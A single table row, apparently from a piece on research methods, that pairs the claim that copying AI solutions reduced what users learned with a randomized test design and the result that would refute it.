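| Copying reduced what users learned | Random assignment to receive solutions or explanations, and a later test without AI | Both groups do equally well on the test |
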